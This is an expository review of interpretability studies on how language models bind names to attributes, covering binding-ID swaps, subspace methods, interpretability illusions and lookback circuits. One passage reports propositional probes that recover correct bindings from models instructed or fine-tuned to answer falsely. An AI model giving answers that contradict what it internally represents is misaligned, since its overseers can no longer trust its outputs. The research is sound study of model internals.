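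The indices may be ordinal, meaning that they preserve the order of the items but are not evenly spaced. When Dai and colleagues replaced the probe's targets of 1, 2, 3, 4 with 1, 3, 9, 27, the probe did almost as well. This test is fairly easy to pass because there are so few positions to distinguish.

*Labelling, Variables, and In-Context Learning in Llama2*, an independent study posted on the forum LessWrong, reached a similar conclusion. It used prompts that attach a label such as "Bob" to an object such as "red square", and found that Llama 2 passes the association "by reference not by value", meaning that the model first carries a pointer to the information and loads the information itself later. The pointer specified a place such as "the third item in the list", not a token position. The author describes the setup as a toy example, and suspects that later attention heads load a "cloud"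 of information from around the item and that punctuation helps mark the location.

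## Swapping bindings by adding vectors at the object and attribute tokens

A pointer such as "the third item in the list" helps a model only if the third item carries something that matches the pointer. Feng and Steinhardt propose that the object and attribute in each pair carry matching labels, separate from the words. If they are right, an experimenter can swap which attribute goes with which object by exchanging the labels of two items without changing the words.

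### The binding-ID account

Feng and Steinhardt suggest that the model gives each pair in a list an abstract binding ID that does not depend on the pair's words. In the prompt that places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, the activations at "Alice" hold the name and ID 1, and those at "France" hold the country and ID 1. The activations at "Bob" and "Thailand" hold ID 2 instead. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country with the same ID, Thailand, and retrieves its capital, Bangkok, from its weights. They also make the stronger claim that nothing else in these activations affects the answer.

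If this mechanism is correct, an experimenter should be able to replace the activations at "France" with those of a different country from another prompt, as long as that country also belonged to a first pair. Moving activations to other token positions should also leave the answers unchanged, which the rotary-position edit confirmed for LLaMA-30b. Feng and Steinhardt argue informally that these two properties imply the whole mechanism. If activations can be replaced in this way, the word and its pair number fully determine what an activation contributes. If activations also work from any token position, the model cannot be pairing them by position and can only use whether their pair numbers match.

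### Replacing the activations of one word

The substitution test checks whether activations from one text can replace those in another. Suppose the host is the text about Alice and Bob, and the donor is "Carol lives in the capital city of Italy. Dan lives in the capital city of Japan". The experimenter runs the model on both, overwrites the host's activations at "France" with the donor's at "Italy", and freezes the rest of the list. The model then answers questions about all four people.

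According to the binding-ID account, Italy now has ID 1, so asking about Alice should produce "Rome", while asking about Bob should still produce "Bangkok". LLaMA-30b behaved this way. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the first name as well as the first country, asking about the new person (Carol, in our example) produced the new answer, and asking about the replaced person produced a nearly even spread over the possible answers.

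"Italy" comes after "Carol" in the donor, so its activations could contain her name. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that earlier studies found that the last word of a group collects information about the other words in it. If the model answered by looking for a country whose activations contain Alice's name, it would no longer find one in the edited list. It might still arrive at "Rome" by elimination, since Thailand's activations would contain Bob's name. But elimination should also have favoured Rome in the run where Carol replaced Alice, and in that run a question about Alice didn't favour any answer. A label shared by all first pairs explains both runs better.

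Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025), in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, ran a harder version of the test on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which reads both images and text. An image might show a green sphere and a red cube, while the text states that the green object contains item P and the red object contains item I. The question asks what the sphere contains. They replaced the image activations of one shape with those of a shape from another image, often one of a different colour. Even when the new shape's colour didn't fit the text's description, the model still assigned it the old shape's item, which it could not have done by matching colours alone.

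The test requires the experimenter to replace everything that represents the word. In the task with sentence-long biographies, Feng and Steinhardt could substitute names but not biographies, because they replaced only the biography's first token.

### Estimating the difference between two labels

Replacing an activation moves its word and its label together. To change the label alone, the experimenter has to know how the two combine. Feng and Steinhardt make the simplest assumption, that the model adds them:

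Z_object = f_E(object) + b_E(k)

Z_attribute = f_A(attribute) + b_A(k)

Here f is the content vector, b is the ID vector and k is the number of the pair. Each ID consists of two vectors, b_E(k) for the object and b_A(k) for the attribute. These "match" if the model treats them as belonging together, even if they are not equal.

Nobody can read b_A(1) off an activation, because any constant vector could move from f to b without changing their sum. The difference between two ID vectors does not have this problem:

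Δ_A = b_A(2) − b_A(1)

Feng and Steinhardt estimate the difference vector for the countries from 500 samples by subtracting the average activation at the first country from the average activation at the second. The countries are drawn at random from one pool, so their average content is the same in both places and cancels. If one coordinate of the activations has a standard deviation of σ and the samples are independent, the error left in the estimate is about σ√(2/500), or 0.06σ. They estimate Δ_E in the same way from the names, and they compute a separate difference vector for each layer in both cases.

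Averaging removes random variation but keeps every regular difference between a second country and a first one. For example, the second country always follows a complete sentence and always comes later in the text. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) average over 200 prompts "with the hope" that the content cancels, and warn that the result could contain systematic errors unrelated to binding. Saravanan and colleagues control the content more tightly by comparing the same green sphere as the first object of one prompt and the second object of another, then averaging over many such comparisons.

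Averaging over more examples cannot show whether Δ_A represents a change of binding or a change of order, because the estimate is defined as the average second item minus the average first.

### The swap, step by step

With the difference vector in hand, the swap takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the text about Alice and Bob and save its activations at every token and layer.
2. Add Δ_A to the activations at "France".
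3. Subtract Δ_A from the activations at "Thailand".
4. Freeze the edited list, then ask where Alice lives and where Bob lives.

If the additive formula is right, the edit has this effect:

France: f_A(France) + b_A(1) + Δ_A = f_A(France) + b_A(2)

Thailand: f_A(Thailand) + b_A(2) − Δ_A = f_A(Thailand) + b_A(1)

France now has the label that matches Bob, and Thailand has the label that matches Alice, so the model should place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

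If each activation had just two coordinates, one for the country and one for the label, France might be (3, 1) and Thailand (5, 2), so Δ_A would be (0, 1). After the edit, France would be (3, 2) and Thailand (5, 1). Swapping the full activations would not have this effect, because each country would keep its label and so stay bound to the same attribute.

The experimenter can instead edit each name and the token after it, adding Δ_E for "Alice" and subtracting it for "Bob". Alice then has the same ID as Thailand, and the pairs swap again. Editing both the names and the countries gives Alice and France ID 2 and Bob and Thailand ID 1, so the original pairs should return.

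### Results with two pairs

Feng and Steinhardt tried all three edits on LLaMA-30b with 100 prompts. The table gives the calibrated accuracy on the original pairs, so a complete swap scores 0%.

| Edited words | Vectors | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | Mean difference | 0% | 3% |
| Names | Mean difference | 0% | 1% |
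| Both | Mean difference | 97% | 99% |
| Countries | Random | 98% | 100% |
| Names | Random | 98% | 100% |
| Both | Random | 97% | 100% |

Erasing the binding alone would have left accuracy at about 50%, so scores near zero mean that the model ranked the other person's city higher almost every time. The score compares only the two cities, so the model might still have printed a different word.

Adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, but that control is easy to pass. The double edit is more informative because it restores the original answers. Its accuracy is within one percentage point of the accuracy with random vectors at the same tokens, so any hidden damage from the edit is probably small.

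Saravanan and colleagues obtained nearly the same pattern with images. Editing either the shapes or the items reduced accuracy from 100% to 5% or less, and editing both restored it to at least 95%. They estimated the vectors from shapes, colours and letters that never appeared in the test, so the vectors were not specific to particular words or images. As a better control than random vectors, they computed a mean-difference vector for the colour words, which the text uses to name each object, and added it at those words. The account predicts no change, because the shape and its item still share a label. Accuracy stayed at 100%, so adding a genuine difference vector somewhere in the prompt is not enough to disrupt the answer.

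### Rotating three pairs

Results from a list of two pairs cannot rule out the possibility that each difference vector simply makes the model choose the answer it would otherwise have rejected. One edit would then swap the answers and two would restore them, as in the table, even if the vectors had nothing to do with matching labels.

Three pairs separate the explanations, because there are now two wrong answers and the account predicts which one the model will give. Add "Carol lives in the capital city of Italy" to the list, and let π be the rotation that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Feng and Steinhardt shift the label of each object as follows, and edit the attributes in the same way with b_A:

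Z_k → Z_k + b_E(π(k)) − b_E(k)

| Labels moved forward by one | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Paris | Bangkok | Rome |
| Names | Bangkok | Rome | Paris |
| Countries | Rome | Paris | Bangkok |
| Names and countries | Paris | Bangkok | Rome |

Moving the names' labels forward gives Alice ID 2, which belongs to Thailand. Moving the countries' labels forward instead gives Italy ID 1, Alice's original ID, so Alice gets Rome. The same rotation therefore has opposite effects at the two kinds of token. With only two pairs, a rotation and its reverse are the same, so both edits have the same effect.

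Feng and Steinhardt rotated the labels in both directions and averaged the results. In LLaMA-30b, the answers followed the predicted rotation on most of their tasks. A vector that only reversed a preference could not have produced this rotation. The main exception to their account was a multiple-choice task.

### How far apart two labels must be

The IDs described so far, numbered 1 and 2, are vectors. Feng and Steinhardt asked whether a vector that lies between two ID vectors, or beyond them, also works as a label.

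They began with a two-pair prompt and subtracted the difference vectors from the second pair, so that both pairs had ID 1. The model could no longer tell them apart, and its accuracy fell to chance. They then gave each pair a new label, built from the differences between the first three IDs:

new label = ID 1 + ηΔ(2) + νΔ(3)

Here Δ(2) and Δ(3) are the steps from the first ID to the second and third, and η and ν are any two numbers, including negative ones. An object and its attribute always received the same η and ν. The researchers fixed the label of one pair, moved the label of the other across a grid, and measured how often the model answered correctly. They used the smaller LLaMA-13b here to save computation.

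When the two labels were close together, accuracy was about 50%. When they were far enough apart, accuracy was high, whether or not the labels resembled any ID the model had produced. This was true even for labels outside the triangle formed by the three original IDs.

Some arithmetic shows why distance could be all that matters. Suppose the model scores the match between an object label e and an attribute label a as eᵀMa, where M is a fixed matrix. An attention head computes its scores in this form, and Feng and Steinhardt speculate that certain heads do compare ID vectors. The original pairs win if their two scores add up to more than the scores of the crossed pairs, which means that

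S = (e₁ − e₂)ᵀ M (a₁ − a₂) > 0

Calibrated accuracy is roughly this comparison, because it removes any advantage that an attribute has under both questions. The formula depends only on differences between labels, so shifting both pairs' labels by the same amount leaves S unchanged. Making the two pairs' labels equal reduces S to zero.

The formula also reproduces the swaps. If the experimenter adds t times Δ_E at the first object and subtracts the same amount at the second, S becomes (1 − 2t)S. A full step (t = 1) reverses the sign of S, so the pairs swap. Full steps at both the objects and the attributes reverse the sign twice, so the original pairs return. A half step (t = 1/2) makes S zero, which erases the binding. Feng and colleagues use half steps at both objects and attributes to erase bindings. They found that moving the labels to their midpoint worked better than moving either pair's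 labels onto the other's.

They also looked for the labels in Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, without relying on the mean differences alone. After erasing the binding, they calculated which small changes to the objects and attributes would together restore the right answers. This amounts to recovering M in the formula above. They kept the 50 strongest directions out of 5,120 and exchanged only that part of the activations between two people. This was enough to swap the bindings of any two people in a list of three, although the calculation had used only lists of two. Random subspaces of any size could not swap the bindings without also swapping the content.

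For swapping the second and third people, the 50 directions worked better than the plane spanned by the mean differences of all three, even though that plane had the advantage of coming from three-person lists. Feng and colleagues suggest this is because the mean differences contain errors unrelated to binding, or because ID vectors vary from prompt to prompt. But when they used the 50 directions to measure how similar two words' labels were, the measure did not clearly separate the second person from the third, so some of the directions probably have nothing to do with binding.

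The same similarity measure hints that the labels follow which person is meant, rather than just counting mentions. In texts that introduce two people and later call them "the former" and "the latter", each phrase had a label similar to that of the person it referred to, whichever phrase came first. This evidence comes from a plot of similarities rather than from editing the labels, so it does not show that the model uses them to answer.

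*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) gives some support to the idea that attention heads make the comparison. It identifies two subspaces in the space where heads match queries with keys, one for order and one for the object's name.

### Statements with three parts

When a statement ties together a name, a country and a hobby, a question can give any two and ask for the third. Feng and Steinhardt tested swaps on pairs of sentences that share one part, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts. Samuel from Italy likes swimming." There are six ways to choose which part is shared, which varies in the question and which is the answer.

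All six gave almost perfect swaps. Editing either the part in the question or the part in the answer alone reduced accuracy on the original pairs from 100% to 3% or less, and editing both restored it to at least 99%. It made no difference whether the question gave the name and asked for the hobby or gave the hobby and asked for the name, so the labels seem to support lookup in both directions. The scores are slightly better than in the capital-city task, probably because the model can copy a hobby from the list but has to recall a capital from its weights.

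However, these tests are easier than full three-way binding because when both people are from Italy, the country doesn't help identify the right sentence, and the model needs to match only two parts. The swap results do not include lists that also contain a Carol from Japan, so it is unclear whether one label per sentence would be enough.

### Adding a step of reasoning

Feng and Steinhardt's task about Elizabeth's favourite colour tests whether the model can reason with the swapped pairs or whether the edit only affects a late copying step. The capital-city task is already weak evidence against the second possibility, since the model has to turn France into Paris after finding it. The colour task adds one more step. In the list, Elizabeth lives in the capital of France and Ryan lives in the capital of Scotland. According to the question, the person living in Edinburgh likes rust and the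 person living in Paris likes tan. After a swap, the model should connect Elizabeth with Scotland, then with Edinburgh, and answer "rust".

LLaMA-65b found the task hard even without an edit:

| Edited words | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 79% |
| Countries | 25% | 28% |
| Names | 24% | 26% |
| Both | 71% | 77% |

The swap looks much weaker than before, because about a quarter of the answers still follow the original pairs. Most of these answers may be the model's ordinary mistakes. If the score compares only the two people's colours, as Feng and Steinhardt's general scoring method does, a model that is right 73% to 79% of the time should pick the wrong person's colour in the other 21% to 27%. After a perfect swap, those mistakes would count as following the original pairs, and their rate is close to the observed 24% to 28%.

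The edited binding seems to survive an extra step of reasoning about as well as the original one does. If the score compared all four colours mentioned in the question, 25% accuracy could also mean that the edit had destroyed the information and left the model guessing at random. But then a second edit would not have brought accuracy back to 71% and 77%.

### Editing every layer at once

All these swaps change a token's activations in every layer. In Tulu-2-13b, which has 40 layers of 5,120 dimensions, that is up to 204,800 numbers per edited token. Because the swaps edit every layer and the rest of the list is frozen, the old label is not available at the edited words to any later part of the model. This makes the edit a strong test of whether labels exist, but a poor way to find out where the model creates or uses them.

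If the heads that produce the answer read a country's label only at layer 15, the edits at the other 39 layers would be unnecessary, but the result would look the same as if all 40 mattered. An edit at one layer could also fail where an edit at all layers succeeds, because heads at earlier layers might already have read the original label, or the token's own later layers might rebuild it from information elsewhere in the sentence.

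Feng and Steinhardt compute a separate difference vector for each layer, so their swap could work even if the label's direction changed from layer to layer. In later work with Tulu-2-13b, Feng and colleagues also edited every layer but used the same 50 directions throughout, and the swap still worked. So the label probably stays within one small subspace, at least over the layers that matter for the answer.

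They also roughly estimated which layers those are. They compared "Matthew lives in Switzerland. Alexander lives in Netherlands." with a version that exchanged the names, and asked the model who lived in Switzerland. For each token and layer, they multiplied the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the answer's score, which approximates how much patching that activation would change the score. Most of the estimated effect came from the name itself, in the middle layers. But gradients predict the effects of small changes, and exchanging two names is not a small change, so the estimate cannot replace actual edits at single layers.

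An edit to the residual stream also does not identify which heads read the label. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) adapted the mean-difference edit to the queries and keys of selected heads in Gemma and Llama models. Changing the label in these queries and keys redirected the heads' attention to the corresponding item and shifted the answer accordingly.

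## Finding and editing the subspace that encodes order

A mean-difference vector may contain more than the label, and the 50-direction swap in Tulu-2-13b suggests that the label takes up only a small part of each activation. Such a set of directions defines a *subspace*. Once experimenters have found the relevant directions, they can plot activations by label and try to move one activation to a chosen place in the list.

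### Three ways to find the directions

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. In 2024, Dai and colleagues applied it to Llama2-7B's activations on 1,000 of the seven-pair box lists, taken at the box's letter in the question, such as "Z" in "Box Z contains the". PCA needs no labels, so they used the order index only afterwards, to colour the plotted points. The index rose steadily along one direction.

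PCA can find the order only if order is among the largest sources of variation in the sample. A fixed template makes this more likely because the wording of the question never changes. Results were similar with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent signals, and with partial least squares, which uses labels, unlike the other two methods.

Feng and colleagues looked for directions that affect the model's answers, whether or not activations vary much along them. Their search has three steps:

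1. Take a list of two pairs and erase the binding by moving both pairs' labels to their midpoint.
2. Add a small vector x to the first object and subtract it from the second. Do the same to the attributes with another vector, y.
3. Ask about both objects and record F(x, y), the average probability of the right attribute.

With nothing added, the model guesses between two attributes, so F(0, 0) is 0.5. The earlier formula for how well the original pairs match, S = (e₁ − e₂)ᵀM(a₁ − a₂), shows what happens next. The objects' labels now differ by 2x and the attributes' labels by 2y, so

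S = 4xᵀMy

If either x or y is zero, S stays at zero. Changing the objects alone therefore reveals nothing, and the same goes for the attributes. The search has to measure how the effect of x depends on y, which is the mixed second derivative:

H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF(0, 0)

Under this formula, H is proportional to M. The method is named after the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives. Feng and colleagues used a singular value decomposition to rank the directions in H by strength, and kept the top 50.

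The method assumes that the model compares labels through a matrix with few important directions, and that the words' content does not affect this comparison. The method needs little data (Feng and colleagues used 20 two-pair lists and the mean-difference vectors), but the computation took about five hours.

They decided against fitting the matrix to labelled examples, because the fit could capture only the kinds of variation in those examples. A comparison with *distributed alignment search* (DAS) supports this decision. DAS uses gradient descent to find a subspace that produces the desired answer when the experimenter swaps its contents between two activations. After training on lists of two pairs, DAS could swap the first two people in a list of three but not the second and third, while the Hessian directions could do both.

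*Partial least squares* (PLS) finds directions along which activations and labels vary together. In 2026, Dai and colleagues used it to train a linear probe that recovers each attribute's object index and relation index from short stories. Two to five directions, out of 4,096, were enough to predict both indices well. For a baseline, they trained on random labels.

| Method | Where the activations come from | What it needs | What it assumes |
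|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Object in the question | Many prompts, no labels | Order is a large source of variation |
| Hessian | Objects and attributes in the list | A few two-pair prompts, their answers and mean-difference vectors | The model compares labels through a few directions |
| PLS | Attributes in the story | Many prompts with both indices labelled | The indices vary roughly linearly with the activations |

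PLS requires the experimenter to decide in advance what the model might be counting. It also finds any direction that correlates with the labels, even one the model never uses. PCA can find unused directions too, so both methods need an edit to show that their directions affect the answer.

### Stepping along the order direction

The 2024 edit starts with the first box in the list. Dai and colleagues ask what it contains, and change the activation of its letter in the question at one middle layer:

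x* = x + αBᵀ(Bx + βv)

Here x is the original activation and x* is the edited one. Each row of B is a direction that PCA found, so Bx gives the activation's coordinates in the subspace, and Bᵀ turns coordinates back into a full-sized vector. The step size is v, the number of steps is β, and α scales the whole edit. For Llama2-7B, they set v to 2.5 and α to 3, and held the coordinate along the second PCA direction fixed.

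If the activation starts at coordinate s along the order direction, the edit moves it to (1 + α)s + αβv, which is 4s + 7.5β. Each step adds 7.5. Taken literally, the formula also multiplies the starting coordinate by four, even with zero steps, so it is not a pure shift.

One of their lists puts coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M, a map in Box H, a coat in Box L, string in Box T, a watch in Box E and meat in Box F. The model then completes "Box Z contains the" as follows:

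| Steps | Answer | Place in the list |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | coffee | 1 |
| 1 | stone | 2 |
| 2 | map | 3 |
| 3 | map | 3 |
| 4 | string | 5 |
| 5 | watch | 6 |
| 6 | meat | 7 |

The map appears twice and the coat doesn't appear at all. Dai and colleagues' explanation is that each place in the list corresponds to a range of coordinates along the order direction, so a step of fixed size can land in the same range twice or jump over a narrow one. Suppose the activation starts at 0.3 and each step adds 1. If "third" covers 2 to 3.6 and "fourth" covers 3.6 to 4.2, then two steps and three steps both land on "third" (at 2.3 and 3.3), and four steps land beyond "fourth" (at 4.3).

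The pattern was more regular when averaged over many lists. Each attribute's logit rose to a peak at roughly the number of steps that matched its place in the list, then fell. After three steps, the fourth attribute was the most common answer. An edit that only damaged the model's ability to find the coffee would not make the other attributes peak one after another.

Dai and colleagues also replaced the fixed step with a measured one. For example, they averaged the difference between the coordinates of fourth boxes and first boxes, then added that average to the coordinates of a first box. This allows for unequal spacing, and the results were similar.

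The edit changes which item the model looks up but leaves its stored representation of the list unchanged, so a later question about Box M should still get the answer "stone". Exchanging labels within the list changes the answers to questions about both objects. Dai and colleagues tested the edit only on questions that name a box and ask for its contents.

They also found that an object and its attribute usually have similar coordinates along the order direction. To get a coordinate for an attribute, they asked the reverse question, such as "The coffee is in". The match held even when seven items shared two, three or five boxes, and distance along this direction identified related pairs better than distance along the other PCA directions. However, the boxes and their contents came in the same overall order in these lists, so a rough measure of how far through the list each word first appeared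 might identify related pairs nearly as well.

### When an edit works through an unused direction

Moving an activation along a direction can change the answer even if the model does not ordinarily use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when an experimenter patches one direction instead of a whole activation. For a direction v of length 1, the patch is

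x_host* = x_host + (vᵀx_donor − vᵀx_host)v

The patch replaces the host's coordinate along the direction v with the donor's and leaves everything else unchanged. It changes the answer only if host and donor differ along v and later layers respond to that difference. The problem is that v can meet these two conditions by combining a *disconnected* direction, which differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output, with a *dormant* direction, which would affect the output but hardly varies on ordinary prompts.

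Their toy network takes in a number x, stores it as (x, 0, x), and computes its output as 0 times the first value, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. The output always equals x, and it comes entirely from the third value. The first value is disconnected because its weight is 0, and the second is dormant because it is always 0.

Let the host input be 2 and the donor input 6, and patch along the diagonal between the first two values, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The host's hidden values change from (2, 0, 2) to (4, 2, 2). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 2 = 6, the same as if the experimenter had patched the third value, even though that value is still 2. The patch activates the dormant second value because the host and donor differ in the disconnected first value.

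Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, with sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The donor prompt differed only in the order of the two names in the first sentence, so this is close to a test of order index. They used DAS to find one direction in a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that earlier work had found to contribute little, and another in the residual stream.

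| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 47% | 4% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 124% | 55% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 141% | 75% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 128% | 63% |

A fall of 100% means that the model no longer prefers either name on average. Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the right answer, yet patching one direction inside it removed nearly half of the preference. Removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of this effect, but should have made no difference if the model normally used the direction. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect.

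MLP layers are especially prone to this problem because many of their directions are disconnected, meaning they cannot affect the layer's output. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer maps 3,072 hidden values to the 768 it adds to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues argue that edits to the residual stream, including the binding edits described here, are less prone to the problem.

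There is a serious objection to calling such directions illusory. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the labels in the toy network are artificial. If we rotate the coordinates so that the diagonal becomes an axis, that axis carries the whole signal, and the other two become a disconnected and dormant pair. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

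Makelov and colleagues respond to the rotation problem by arguing that, in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. I find this fairly convincing for the MLP result, but the distinction then depends on treating those components as meaningful units.

 The distinction is therefore more useful as a warning about a particular edit than as a general test of what a model represents.

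Methods for finding binding directions differ in how prone they are to the illusion, which requires both a dormant direction and a disconnected one. A dormant direction hardly varies on ordinary prompts, so PCA and PLS, which find directions of variation, give it almost no weight. A disconnected direction has no effect on the answer, so it contributes nothing to the Hessian. Each of these methods therefore tends to leave out one of the two directions. DAS can combine both because it optimises the result of the patch itself.

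This argument covers the choice of direction but not the size of the edit. Even along a direction that the model uses, an edit can cause unusual behaviour if it pushes an activation far beyond its normal range. The 2024 edit may do this, because its formula multiplies the starting coordinate by four before adding any steps. Grant and colleagues' warning about out-of-range activations therefore applies here, and Liu and Chen's test of later neurons would be a useful check.

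### Reading bindings with propositional probes

The Hessian directions can also recover bindings without any edits. Feng and colleagues used them to build *propositional probes*, which turn a model's activations into statements such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy).

First, a separate probe for each category (names, countries, foods and occupations) checks every token and returns either a word from that category or nothing. Then, for each country, food or occupation, the procedure chooses the name whose activation has the most similar label. It measures the similarity of two activations z_s and z_t as

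d(s, t) = z_sᵀ U S² Uᵀ z_t

where U holds the 50 Hessian directions and S their strengths.

Feng and colleagues trained the category probes on simple templates about two people, each with a country, a favourite food and an occupation. They then tested the whole procedure on versions that GPT-3.5-turbo had rewritten as short stories and translated into Spanish. For comparison, they also prompted the model directly about each fact. In the table, "all correct" is the share of texts for which a method recovered exactly the six correct statements. "Overlap" is the number of statements in both the method's output and the correct set, divided by the number in either.

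| Text | Asking the model: all correct | Asking the model: overlap | Probes: all correct | Probes: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 100% | 1.00 | 97% | 0.99 |
| Stories | 93% | 0.98 | 55% | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 40% | 0.78 | 26% | 0.78 |
| Templates after "Always answer the opposite." | 7% | 0.49 | 98% | 0.99 |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer them wrongly | 0% | 0.00 | 9% | 0.68 |

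The probes depended heavily on the Hessian directions. When 50 random directions replaced them, the probes never recovered all six statements from a template, and the overlap fell to 0.33. A probe that found all the words but attached half of them to the wrong person would also score 0.33 (three correct statements out of nine different ones). Directions from DAS gave only slightly better results.

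In the last two rows of the table, the model gave wrong answers while its activations still contained mostly correct pairings. A changed answer therefore does not by itself show that an edit changed the stored binding.

Feng and colleagues found that the Hessian directions partly reflect the relative order of the words, not just binding.

In 2026, Dai and colleagues compared PLS with the Hessian method on texts that place a nurse and a chief executive in different countries, then state the gender of the person in each country. When the genders went against stereotype, asking Tulu-2-13b directly gave 56% accuracy, the Hessian method 83% and PLS 94%. (They estimated the first two figures from a chart.) But they had trained PLS on labelled examples of the same template with different words, while the Hessian directions came from lists of names and countries. The result shows that PLS works well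 when labelled examples in the right format are available, but not that it finds a better representation of binding in general.

### A grid of objects and relations

A single order direction can distinguish the first person from the second, but not the city where someone was born from the city where they live. When Dai and colleagues plotted the attributes in their stories along the two strongest PLS directions, the points formed a rough grid, with attributes of the same object lined up one way and attributes with the same relation lined up the other. They call each combination of object and relation a *cell*.

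Dai and colleagues tested whether the relation index reflects meaning as well as order by writing stories with four relations, some of which had similar meanings. In one, Bob works as a coach and serves as an editor, but hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. Other versions had three relations with similar meanings and one that differed, placed either first or last.

Across the three versions, attributes with similar relations had similar coordinates, and the boundary between the groups moved when the meaning changed. This pattern was much less clear along random directions. If the grid recorded only order, the similarities should have been the same in all three versions, so it seems to reflect meaning as well. However, in each published example, a contrasting word such as "but" or "yet" separates the two groups, so the coordinates might partly reflect sentence structure.

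The grid also shifts with the topic. Directions that PLS found in stories about cities, for example, did not always predict the indices in stories about jobs. Adding the average difference between the two topics improved the predictions. But Dai and colleagues calculated this difference separately for each cell, so the correction contained information about the right indices. The correction alone sometimes predicted the indices better than the uncorrected activation did.

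Questions by analogy, such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", test whether the model uses the grid. Sean lives in Perm, so the answer is the city where Jose lives. A direct question would repeat words from the story, such as "living in", and the model might find the answer by matching them.

They then mapped the plane of the two PLS directions. They chose 10,000 points within the range of the learned subspace. For attributes from 50 stories, they edited each attribute's activation in the story using each point as a target. After each edit, they asked the question that the attribute answers and recorded the attribute's logit. They then marked which cell's attribute scored highest at each point, which produced a map divided into regions, roughly in rows and columns.

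The map shows that the model is sensitive to these directions, but not that moving an attribute into another cell makes it the answer to a different question. An attribute's logit should be highest at its own starting point, where the edit does least. If any movement within the plane reduced the logit, the map would still divide into regions around the starting points. The reported scale of the edit, α = −0.4, adds to this concern, because the formula, taken literally, would move the activation away from the target when α is negative.

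Some cells were also missing from the maps. Dai and colleagues found that the logit curves of several attributes overlapped in two dimensions, and they suggest that the model needs more than two directions to separate those cells.

In a control experiment, accuracy fell sharply as disturbances to the attributes along the PLS directions grew, but disturbances along random directions had little or no effect. This makes general damage an unlikely explanation, although random directions are an easy control to pass.

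Steering the indices gives stronger evidence, because we can predict which new answer should become more likely. Suppose a table was made in Australia, while a brush was made in China and designed in France. The model should complete "table to Australia, brush to" with "China". Dai and colleagues increased the relation index of "Australia" in the question by one, from "made in" to "designed in", and the answer changed to "France". They shifted the index by adding the average difference between neighbouring indices along five PLS directions in the middle layers.

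They also increased the object index at the object named in the question, and increased either index at the last token of the prompt. In all these tests, the logit of the original answer fell and that of the predicted answer rose, in both Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. These logits do not show how often the model's top answer changed. Still, the edits at the last token suggest that the model combines the two indices there before retrieving the attribute.

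## Patching the answer position, and why order alone fails in long lists

At the last token of "The square is green, the circle is blue. The circle is", a model must identify an item in the list before it can copy its colour. Patching the answer position at this stage can show how the model identifies the item. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, did this with stories about two characters and concluded that the model uses the order index. Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tested lists of up to 20 items and found that the order index is only one of three signals the model uses.

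### The lookback mechanism

A *lookback*, in Prakash and colleagues' terms, lets a later token retrieve information from an earlier one by matching two copies of the same label:

1. An early token carries a label, such as "first character".
2. Attention copies the label to a second token. There it serves as an *address* and sits beside the *payload*, the content that the model may need later.
3. Attention also copies the label to a later token, such as the answer position, where it serves as a *pointer*.
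4. At the later token, an attention head turns the pointer into a query, which matches the key that it computes from the address. The head therefore attends to the second token and copies the payload.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this pattern because the story comes before the question. Storing each item with an address is easier than preparing an answer to every possible question.

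In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. If asked what the cup contains, the model should answer "coffee" for Carla's belief and "unknown" for Bob's. On their account, the model answers the question about Carla with two lookbacks. The first uses the order labels of "Carla" and "cup" to find the order label of the matching drink, which is "second". The other lookback then uses that label to fetch the word "coffee".

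They tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which answered between 88% and 96% of such questions correctly without any edit. Most of the smaller models they tried did much worse. Each patching experiment used 80 samples that the model had answered correctly.

To test the second lookback, they made a donor that introduces Carla and her cup first and replaces both drinks, so that her cup now contains tea. They then copied the donor's vector at the final colon of the prompt into the host. The possible contents of that vector predict different answers:

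| Content of the patched vector | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The names "Carla" and "cup" | coffee |
| The order label "first" | beer |
| The donor's answer | tea |

In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, patching any layer from 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", which is the wrong answer to both prompts. Patching after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. The answer position therefore seems to hold a pointer until about layer 52 and the drink itself by layer 56. Patching only a selected subspace of the vector gave the same results.

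With only two drinks, however, the model would also output "beer" if the patch merely suppressed "coffee". Prakash and colleagues ran a further check on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with three characters, three objects and three drinks, and found the same mechanism.

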